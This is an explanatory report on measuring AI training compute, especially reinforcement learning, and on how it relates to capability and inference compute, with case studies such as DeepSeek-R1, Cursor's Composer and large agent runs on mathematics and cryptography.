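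Epoch AI's database lists a training compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models, and a separate fine-tuning figure for 260. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives these figures a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. GPT-4's figure is classed as speculative.

When a developer discloses very little about a model, Epoch AI may estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to better-documented models. These estimates can't be used to test whether a given amount of compute produces a given capability, because they are derived from capability, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses. The method would probably also overstate compute for reasoning models, because RL has raised their scores with so little additional compute.

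### Counting the compute of reinforcement learning

Pretraining costs 6 FLOP per parameter per token. RL costs somewhat more, because the model first has to write the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) breaks down the cost for a model with N active parameters whose attempts total T tokens:

- Writing the attempts takes 2NT.
- Running a reference model over them takes another 2NT. The reference is a fixed copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far.
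- Updating the parameters takes 6NT.

The total is 10NT, or 8NT without a reference model, so RL takes between a third and two-thirds more FLOP per token than pretraining.

That still understates how much of a developer's hardware RL occupies. In pretraining, a chip processes long stretches of text at once. In RL, the model writes answers one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters and a record of the earlier tokens from memory, which leaves much of its capacity for arithmetic idle. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and at 5–20% in RL. Their appendix uses a lower range for RL, 1–10%. They made these assumptions to estimate costs, and actual rates surely vary between developers.

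Suppose a developer splits its chip time equally between pretraining and RL, and the chips run at 25% of peak FLOP/s in pretraining and 12.5% in RL. RL then accounts for half the cost but only a third of the FLOP. If RL runs at 5% of peak, it accounts for a sixth of the FLOP. RL can therefore become the most expensive part of training well before it makes up most of the FLOP total.

A developer that wants to get FLOP from hardware records can use the formula in the EU's guidelines, which *Thomson* follows:

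C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. Any error in U causes a proportional error in C. The Thomson team measured U for each stage of training its small model and used those values for the large one. U also depends on the number format used for H. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* puts DeepSeek-V3's pretraining at about 23% of the chips' 8-bit peak. The same FLOP come to about a third of their 16-bit peak.

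### DeepSeek-R1 under the five counts

Pretraining is the easy part. DeepSeek-V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and, by Epoch AI's reckoning, 2.66 million hours on H800 chips.

After training R1-Zero, DeepSeek went back to the base model, V3-Base, fine-tuned it on examples that included cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs, and applied RL again. According to Epoch AI, the resulting model supplied about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek combined these with 200,000 samples from V3's post-training and fine-tuned the base model again on the combined set. A last RL stage of 1,700 steps followed, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. R1's parameters therefore come from V3-Base, and R1-Zero contributed only data. On a strict reading, R1-Zero's RL run is an input to R1 and not part of its final run, though most accounts add it to the RL total.

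The distinction matters because R1-Zero took most of the chip time. *DeepSeek-R1* gives 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1.

The FLOP figure is less certain. DeepSeek's published settings already make Epoch AI's early estimate for the RL run look too high. The sum behind it was:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

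The numbers of questions and attempts came from DeepSeek's earlier work, and Epoch AI called them its biggest source of uncertainty. The estimate is also too high to be possible, because even at their full 8-bit speed, R1-Zero's chips could have performed only about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 101,000 chip hours.

One better estimate assumes that the chips ran at 5–20% of their 16-bit peak during R1-Zero's training hours, which gives between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Another applies the formula above to DeepSeek's 10,400 steps, with a total of 512 attempts per step and the same average length of 4,000 tokens, and gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That would mean the chips ran at about 2% of peak, which is low but within the range in Denain and Wu's appendix. R1-Zero's run therefore added between 0.2% and 2% to the FLOP of pretraining, while taking about 4% as much chip time.

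| Count | What it adds for DeepSeek-R1 | H800-hours | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 2,660,000 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Final run | R1's own post-training | +41,000 | +0.7 to 2.9 × 10^22 |
| Final run with inputs | R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data | +106,000 | +1.9 to 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Development | Experiments and discarded runs | unpublished | unpublished |
| Research budget | All DeepSeek's research | unpublished | unpublished |

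The FLOP figures in the two middle rows are based on 5–20% of peak 16-bit performance. By these figures, Epoch AI's total of 4 × 10^24 for R1 should be nearer 3.4 × 10^24, a small change compared with its error bands. Choosing among the first three counts makes little difference for R1, because pretraining accounts for most of the compute in each.

### How large the RL share is in other models

The RL share is tiny in two other well-documented reasoning models of 2025. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 H100-hours for RL, more chip time than R1-Zero. Epoch AI converts this to about 10^23 FLOP, under 1% of the 4 × 10^25 that Meta used to pretrain the original Llama model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At perhaps 10,000 tokens an attempt, that is 460 million tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this takes under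 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining.

However, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on data from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used data from OpenAI's o3-mini. They learned much of their reasoning from models that had already been through RL, so the total would be far larger if it included the compute used to train those earlier models. Epoch AI cautions that such cases may be of little use for understanding models like o1 and o3, which had no stronger reasoning model to learn from.

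For Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, Cursor scaled up RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. Post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model had, according to a Cursor statement relayed by Digital Applied. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL". If the other 15% was used to train the open base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the total is about 6.7 times the base model's training compute. RL's share is lower than 85%, because that figure also includes the further pretraining Cursor did on the base model before RL.

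Cursor's figures are the clearest public evidence that post-training can use more compute than pretraining, but they may not be typical. A company that starts from someone else's open model doesn't have to pretrain its own, so it can put nearly all its compute into the later stages. Some other developers who start this way use very little RL. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours for the RL run behind its released model, out of roughly 53,000 in total. Continued pretraining and fine-tuning took most of the rest. The total excludes the original base model, discarded runs and the compute used to translate data.

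The evidence on the leading labs is indirect. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described the labs' spending on RL as small next to pretraining. By 2026, SemiAnalysis described the same labs as intent on scaling up RL compute. RL may now take half or more of the chip time in some frontier training runs, but this is an extrapolation from its rapid growth in 2025.

### Final runs and research budgets

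The final run is a minority of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models they released. They used stock-market filings for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
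| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided each model's FLOP by the speed its chips probably achieved, then multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which they could only estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share drops to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research spending on them.

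These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often through failed jobs and waiting between runs.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can learn from their publications or train on their models' outputs. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle it. The shares still give forecasters a rough way to estimate a developer's largest run from its total research spending. They can divide the total by at least four to ten, and by more if the developer releases several large models in a year.

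The two totals can rank models differently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its development as a whole probably used more.

### One question, two answers

Suppose forecasters are asked whether anyone will release a coding model "trained with more than 10^25 FLOP" by a certain date, and Composer 2.5 is the best candidate. Cursor hasn't published a FLOP total. If the base model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the question resolves "no" if only pretraining counts, but "yes" if post-training is included, because the base model is 15% of the total, which is then 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

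The answer can reverse again depending on whether Cursor's 85% is a share of FLOP or of chip time, which Cursor doesn't specify. If it is chip time, and the chips ran a third as efficiently in Cursor's training as in the original pretraining, the additional training used about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That brings the total to 8.7 × 10^24, so the answer is "no" even with all the post-training counted. To have a single answer, the question would need to specify which stages count, whether to include the base model's compute, and how to convert chip time into FLOP.

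## How much capability reinforcement learning buys

A forecaster can't work out how much capability RL added from the FLOP it used alone. For pretraining, researchers have a scaling law in which loss falls as a small power of compute over many orders of magnitude. They published little comparable work on RL for language models until late 2025, and the laws they have fitted since then come from models much smaller than frontier models, mostly on mathematics tasks.

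### One training step

RL on checkable problems repeats the cycle that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero: sample attempts, score them, adjust the parameters and sample again. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a more elaborate version called ScaleRL, which they developed mostly at Meta. In their standard setup, a step goes as follows:

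- One group of GPUs, the generators, writes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, or 768 in all. An attempt can use up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning. At that limit the software inserts a sentence announcing that time is up, and the model has to answer.
- A checker marks each answer right or wrong. The algorithm subtracts the problem's average mark from each attempt's mark and drops any problem on which all 16 attempts got the same mark.
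- A second group of GPUs, the trainers, adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.
- The trainers send the new parameters to the generators, which have kept writing in the meantime. Some attempts therefore come from parameters several updates old, and the algorithm reweights them to correct for this.

The training set has about 52,000 problems, and extra compute goes to repeat passes through them. At 48 problems a step, one pass takes about 1,100 steps. Once the model solves a problem at least 90% of the time, the software removes it for good. Extra compute therefore helps only while the set still has problems of the right difficulty, whereas in pretraining the model gets some feedback from every token.

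### What OpenAI's charts imply

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME. One plotted the score against RL training compute and the other against the compute spent on each answer. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from them. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), judged that each axis covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude. Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, then read off the scores at each end:

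- 100 times more RL compute raised the score from about 33% to about 66%.
- 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to about 80%.

The RL line gains 16.5 percentage points per order of magnitude, and the inference line gains 30. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same improvement. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference therefore takes 100² = 10,000 times more RL.

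The compute needed to go from 20% to 80% depends a little on the shape of the curve. On a straight line, gaining 60 points at 16.5 per OOM would take 3.6 OOMs, or about 4,300 times the compute. Ord assumes that the charts show the middle of an S-curve, since a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. On the usual S-curve, each OOM multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. The two OOMs on the chart raise the score from 33% to 66%, which multiplies the odds by about 4. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, which is 4², so it takes four OOMs, or about 10,000 times the compute.

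A chart from OpenAI's launch of o3 covers a longer range, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew by four orders of magnitude. By the same method, going from 20% to 80% would take about 3.7 orders of magnitude, or 4,500 times the compute.

Ord also compared models by the tokens they use. If 10 times more RL improves scores as much as about 3 times more inference (the square root of 10), then o1 should need about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and OpenAI's charts roughly show this. They show a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute and Ord had to assume it was ten times o3's.

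To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used an estimate that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Matching those three OOMs of inference takes six OOMs of RL, so a jump the size of the one between GPT generations would take a million times more RL compute. This figure is much less certain than the 10,000. The rate Aschenbrenner used, 1.2 OOMs of inference for each OOM of training, comes from the board game Hex and gives about 60,000 instead.

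Scaling up RL added little to total training compute while RL was a small part of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord concluded in October 2025 that other developers were close behind and that after one more tenfold increase they would reach "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". RL compute can still grow after that, as fast as total training compute does.

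### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. It mainly objects that the evidence for the 10,000 figure is weak, because Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and small details of a training run can change a scaling trend.

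The reply also argues that RL methods have probably improved since o1 and o3, when RL was so small a part of the cost that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison of methods, ScaleRL's score rises more than twice as fast with the logarithm of compute as the score of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Doubling the slope halves the number of OOMs needed for the same gain. If OpenAI's methods had improved by as much, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to about 100, and each OOM of RL compute would add as much capability as an OOM of inference compute. That comparison used far less compute than o1 and o3 did, so it shows only how sensitive the estimate is to the slope.

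Any fixed exchange rate between training and inference compute also has limits, because for some tasks more inference can't make up for missing training. Many of the long software tasks that METR uses, for example, were out of reach for earlier models however many tokens they used, and became possible after more RL.

### Fitted laws for RL compute

OpenAI's curves describe the training of two products. Khatri and colleagues ran controlled experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, and fitted this S-curve to the results:

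R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on 1,000 held-out problems, and C is RL compute in GPU-hours. R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Three other groups have fitted laws to language models or models built like them. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models of many sizes on mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a curve fitted to one stage of training predicts the next. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varied pretraining and RL together, using chess because full sweeps on ordinary language models would have cost too much.

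| Study | Models | Test of the law | Curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion parameters; Llama 4 Scout, with 17 billion active | First 50,000 GPU-hours used to predict 100,000 | S-curve with a ceiling |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion; Llama 3, 1 to 70 billion | Models up to 32 billion used to predict 72 billion | Power law in the error rate |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | Chess models, 20 to 680 million; a 1-billion mathematics model | Each run predicted from the others | Straight line in log compute |
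| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3, 14 billion | First 200 steps used to predict 350 | S-curve and straight line compared |

The S-curve predicted Khatri and colleagues' longest run well. That run took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, which reach about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If the GPUs ran at 5–20% of that speed, the run used between 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a little more than R1-Zero's RL run. But the forecast extrapolated to only twice the compute, and a similar test on Scout went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, a factor of 2.8. If compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 2.8 is about nine months of growth, while forecasts based on training compute extend over several orders of magnitude.

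In the team's 16,000-hour runs, B was about 2, so going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B), or 4 times the compute. Ord's figure of 10,000 times corresponds to a B of 0.3. The difference is probably so large because the curves describe different things. In the ScaleRL runs, one small model climbed quickly towards its ceiling, a pass rate of about 61%. OpenAI's charts may combine several such climbs, each with better problems or methods than the last and so a higher ceiling. If so, compute explains only part of the progress from o1 to o3.

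In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Longer attempts and larger batches slowed early progress but led to higher final scores. Model size mattered most for forecasting. Scout, the larger model, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth as much RL compute.

Under Tan and colleagues' law, which has no ceiling, each tenfold increase in RL compute cuts the error rate by the same proportion. That proportion grows with model size but levels off beyond about 32 billion parameters. Over a short range, curves with and without a ceiling look alike. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the same runs and could hardly tell them apart until they extended training to nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics then stayed closer to the straight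 line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted.

Both groups found that results depended on the domain. Cheng and colleagues' predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, mathematics training barely helped with code or science questions, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A law fitted to one domain is therefore weak evidence for or against a forecast of general ability.

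Leading developers have published little evidence on this. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows success on training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, and steady gains on held-out problems. This agrees with the smaller experiments, but the steps aren't converted to FLOP, so forecasters can't compare the slope with slopes from other work.

The chess experiments come closest to what a compute-indexed forecast needs. The researchers pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then applied RL on puzzles. Their law is:

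score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

The first term is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, and the researchers could predict this score closely from the pretraining loss. The second term is the gain from further RL compute. The gain per OOM, g, rises with the number of pretraining tokens and, less strongly, with model size. More pretraining therefore raises both the starting score and the gain from each OOM of RL. The 1-billion-parameter mathematics model showed the same pattern.

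The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also changes as the total grows. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. This suggests that the value of a FLOP of RL relative to a FLOP of pretraining depends on how much pretraining came first.

### How much feedback the model gets

RL may need so much compute because it gives the model very little information to learn from, as Ord argues in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model is given the correct next token after every prediction. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of up to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that the model gets about 3 bits of information per token for most of the run. GPT-4's size is roughly consistent with this estimate. By Ord's figures, its 10^12 or so parameters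 can store some 3 × 10^13 bits, and it trained on about 10^13 tokens, which works out to about 3 bits of storage per token.

In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per attempt, and only when it succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it gets less than half a bit. If an attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that the longest tasks in METR's tests take a model about a million tokens, which would widen the gap to a factor of 3 million.

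Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less from pretraining text than they allow. He also notes that developers can sometimes reward partial success, which carries more than 1 bit, and that some information is more useful than other information. A model nearly always benefits from learning whether a solution worked, but rarely from learning the exact wording of a stranger's forum comment.

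DeepSeek's published settings show how much this last point could matter. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, which gave it at most about 5.3 million bits (less than 700 kilobytes) of information about whether its answers were correct. Yet its AIME score rose about fivefold. Either those bits were unusually useful or the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

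Ord's explanation is that RL teaches narrow skills in depth. Pretraining made models better at thousands of things nobody had planned for, and Ord expects RL to do much less of that. Tan and colleagues found weak transfer from mathematics to other subjects, which is consistent with this explanation.

Cotra's effective horizon length expresses a similar idea, and in her formula the compute needed is proportional to it. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested a simple version of this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. Their model labelled images of handwritten digits and got a reward for each correct label, but the training algorithm also credited each reward to earlier actions, over a horizon they varied from 1 step to 256. Longer horizons made the feedback harder to interpret without changing the task.

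They found that the number of samples needed is the sum of two parts, one fixed by the task and one proportional to the horizon:

samples = a + b × horizon

If a is 90 and b is 1, a horizon of 10 steps needs 100 samples and a horizon of 100 steps needs 190, so a tenfold increase in the horizon less than doubles the number of samples. The number becomes roughly proportional to the horizon, as in Cotra's formula, only when the horizon is long enough that a is negligible. This suggests that long-horizon training needs fewer samples than she assumed. But the model in this experiment got a reward at every step, and a reasoning model may get one only after thousands of tokens, so sparse rewards could raise the number again.

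Later work on logic problems suggests that one horizon multiplier won't fit every task. *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* varied how many steps a proof needed and how rich its logic was. The RL compute required grew as a power of the number of steps, with a larger exponent for richer logic.

### Whether RL adds ability or draws it out

R1-Zero's 700 kilobytes fit the view of many researchers that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and the RL-trained model solves it every time, RL has made an existing ability reliable.

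Yue and colleagues ran this test in 2025. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, their RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. More RL didn't move the crossing point to a higher number of attempts. The essay infers that the base model's score at the crossing point may be a limit on what RL can achieve. It also cites a result in which supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 reasoning examples made models perform comparably to RL-trained ones.

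A smaller test, reported in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), had the same result. The researchers took 29 school-level mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered incorrectly before RL and correctly after it. The pre-RL model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The problems were easy and the RL run was short, so this shows little about long runs on hard problems. The researchers think sustained RL can add modest real improvements.

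Some evidence suggests that RL adds new ability too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features (patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning) that had no measurable role early in RL but a clear one by the end. Most of the reasoning features that RL strengthened, however, already existed in the base model. In the chess experiments, RL on easy puzzles mainly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. RL on hard puzzles sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

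In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported both patterns in the same model. After mathematics RL, Qwen3's pass@1 on the planning task BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. On the 2024 AIME, pass@1 also rose, but pass@1024 fell. Adding coding problems to the training set reversed the change on another benchmark.

They argue that a change in how often the model picks each strategy can explain all of this. Pass@k depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If RL raises the success rate to 1 in 100, the model is almost certain to solve it at least once, although it has learned no new strategy. RL can also make a rare but necessary strategy disappear. So neither a rise nor a fall in pass@1024 proves whether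 RL can create new abilities.

Their inspection of the solutions is also ambiguous. On 240 questions, 12.7% of the RL-trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses in 2% of its attempts has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Meta found that pass@16 rose along with pass@1 for Muse Spark, but 16 attempts is also too few to show whether RL added new abilities.

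Some of the disagreement is over terminology. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes new abilities to the search, interaction or new information that comes with RL, not to rewards alone. The distinction between eliciting an ability and creating one may not matter to a user, since an ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts is useless unless something can pick out the successful attempt. It matters a great deal for extrapolation, because it determines whether further RL can keep raising capability.

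If RL only elicits abilities a model gained in pretraining, a forecast can keep its scale based on pretraining compute and add a one-time bonus for RL. Capabilities would arrive earlier, but further progress would again depend on pretraining, so continuing to add RL FLOP to the index would overstate a model's ability. If RL adds new abilities, a model could pass a threshold with no further pretraining, and the forecast would need to treat RL compute as a separate input, with its own gain per FLOP in each domain.

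The evidence from chess favours treating pretraining and RL as two separate inputs, with pretraining setting both the starting level and the return on RL. But forecasters can't yet apply the fitted values to frontier models. The values come from chess models trained with at most about 10^20 FLOP of RL and from one small mathematics model, whereas the largest training runs passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

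## How inference compute substitutes for training compute

A model's score depends on its training and on how much inference compute it may use. Khatri and colleagues cut off each attempt at 12,288 tokens of reasoning, so their results apply to models working under that limit. A forecast of what a model can do therefore has to include an inference budget, which is the amount of tokens, FLOP, money or time the model may use on the task.

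### Capability at a stated budget

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover the smallest type of key from about 2^64 to 2^38. Finding and checking it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

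Part of that money paid for running several copies of the model at once. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, while another pursued it until both agreed that it worked. With a budget for one copy and one try, the model might well have missed the attack.

A second project, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, cost about the same and used a billion output tokens, but spending more wasn't enough by itself. In early runs the model wrote that such a well-studied cipher left nothing easy to find, and a researcher had to prompt it several times to keep looking for new ideas.

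OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a much larger budget. About 10,000 agents, copies of an unreleased model that could run code and exchange messages, worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens of OpenAI's whole effort, which also covered other problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, $50 per million tokens, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

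If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week, as Aschenbrenner assumed, 130 billion tokens is more than 10,000 years of one person's work. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses about 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so writing 130 billion tokens would take about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or only 0.2% of its training compute. OpenAI hasn't published its model's size, and this estimate omits the compute for reading messages and code output, so the real figure could be several times higher.

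The token count also leaves out some of the help the agents had. Nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents, and staff used its coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups.

A forecast that models trained with 10^27 FLOP will prove major open theorems could come true for a company willing to spend millions of dollars on one problem but not for a mathematician with an ordinary subscription, even though both would be using a model with the same training compute.

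### Curves of equal capability

Let S(T, I) be the score of a model trained with T FLOP that can use up to I FLOP on each task. The pairs (T, I) that give the same score form a curve of equal capability. When both axes are logarithmic, the steepness of this curve is the exchange rate, the number of OOMs of extra inference compute that make up for one OOM less training compute.

The tradeoff curve between training and inference compute is roughly L-shaped. Over a middle range, a developer can substitute one for the other. Outside that range, a model with too little training stops improving however long it runs, and a model with very little inference compute gains less and less from further training.

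Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated the size of the middle range for several techniques in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists their results, which give the largest exchange each technique allows:

| Technique | Training compute (OOMs) | Inference compute (OOMs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
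| Pruning (removing parameters that matter little) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Many attempts, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

From these they drew a rule of thumb: each technique saves about 1 OOM of either kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. Ruiloba Portilla restates this as 1 to 2 OOMs more inference for about 1 OOM less training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead gives 1 OOM less inference for 1 to 2 OOMs more training. Both can be right because the more a developer already relies on one kind of compute, the less of the other kind an extra OOM replaces.

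The rule predates reasoning models, and Villalobos and Atkinson had no estimate for chain of thought, the technique reasoning models depend on most. Their results explain why the most expensive AI runs of 2026 went into mathematics and cryptography. When a computer can check an answer with little compute, a developer can let a model make millions of attempts and keep the one that works, and this extra inference substitutes for 3 orders of magnitude of training compute. A researcher can test the HAWK attack by running it. For the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra wrote and verified a machine-checkable version in 17 hours. The AES result was harder to check, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in a method the model had found in a week.

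The exchange rate also affects how developers split their compute. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) for training and 100 for serving its users. If the rate is one for one, it could use 10 for each and give users the same quality with 20 zettaFLOP instead of 101. More generally, Epoch AI shows that when r OOMs of inference replace 1 OOM of training, total compute is lowest when training gets r times as much as inference. A company with many users therefore has good reason to train more and use less compute per answer, so its models may be capable of much more than its public products show.

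The inference compute used on a single hard problem isn't multiplied by millions of users. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a developer with only one question to answer could let a model write trillions of tokens, as many as it trained on, before the inference compute became noticeable next to pretraining compute. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 1% of the 10^13 tokens Ord gives as typical for training a GPT-4-level model.

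Ord also turned the exchange rate into a formula:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

The coefficient of 0.7 corresponds to an exchange rate of about 1.4 OOMs of inference compute per OOM of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP. The result is sensitive to the coefficient. Ord (2025) later estimated in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that ten times more inference is worth between 3 and 10 times more pretraining. Over 4 OOMs, that range puts the same model anywhere from about 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. Ord warned that gains often level off after a few OOMs, in which case the formula overestimates the equivalent training compute.

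### A test on benchmark results from 2026

In August 2026 Ruiloba Portilla looked for these curves in published results. He took benchmark runs from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. He covered four benchmarks:

- GPQA Diamond
- the 2025 AIME
- Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions
- a test of reasoning over long documents

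He then grouped the runs into eight bands by number of output tokens and into bands half an order of magnitude wide by training compute. For each combination, he averaged the ten best scores.

Scores levelled off at high token counts on all four benchmarks and in every half-year he examined, although newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and could usually use more tokens before their scores levelled off. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the same general pattern, with steady gains over a wide range of inference compute followed by diminishing returns. The steady gains are less impressive than they look on the usual charts, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute. A straight line on such a chart means that capability grows only with the logarithm of compute, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains.

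Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget, which supports the idea that inference can't replace training indefinitely. But most closed models' training compute is an estimate, and Epoch AI infers some of its estimates from benchmark scores. Any of these in the data would help create the pattern. Models with more training compute may also be newer and have better algorithms, which would raise their scores. And Ruiloba Portilla didn't study runs that make many attempts and keep the best, so the flattening he found doesn't show where a system like OpenAI's 10,000 agents would level off.

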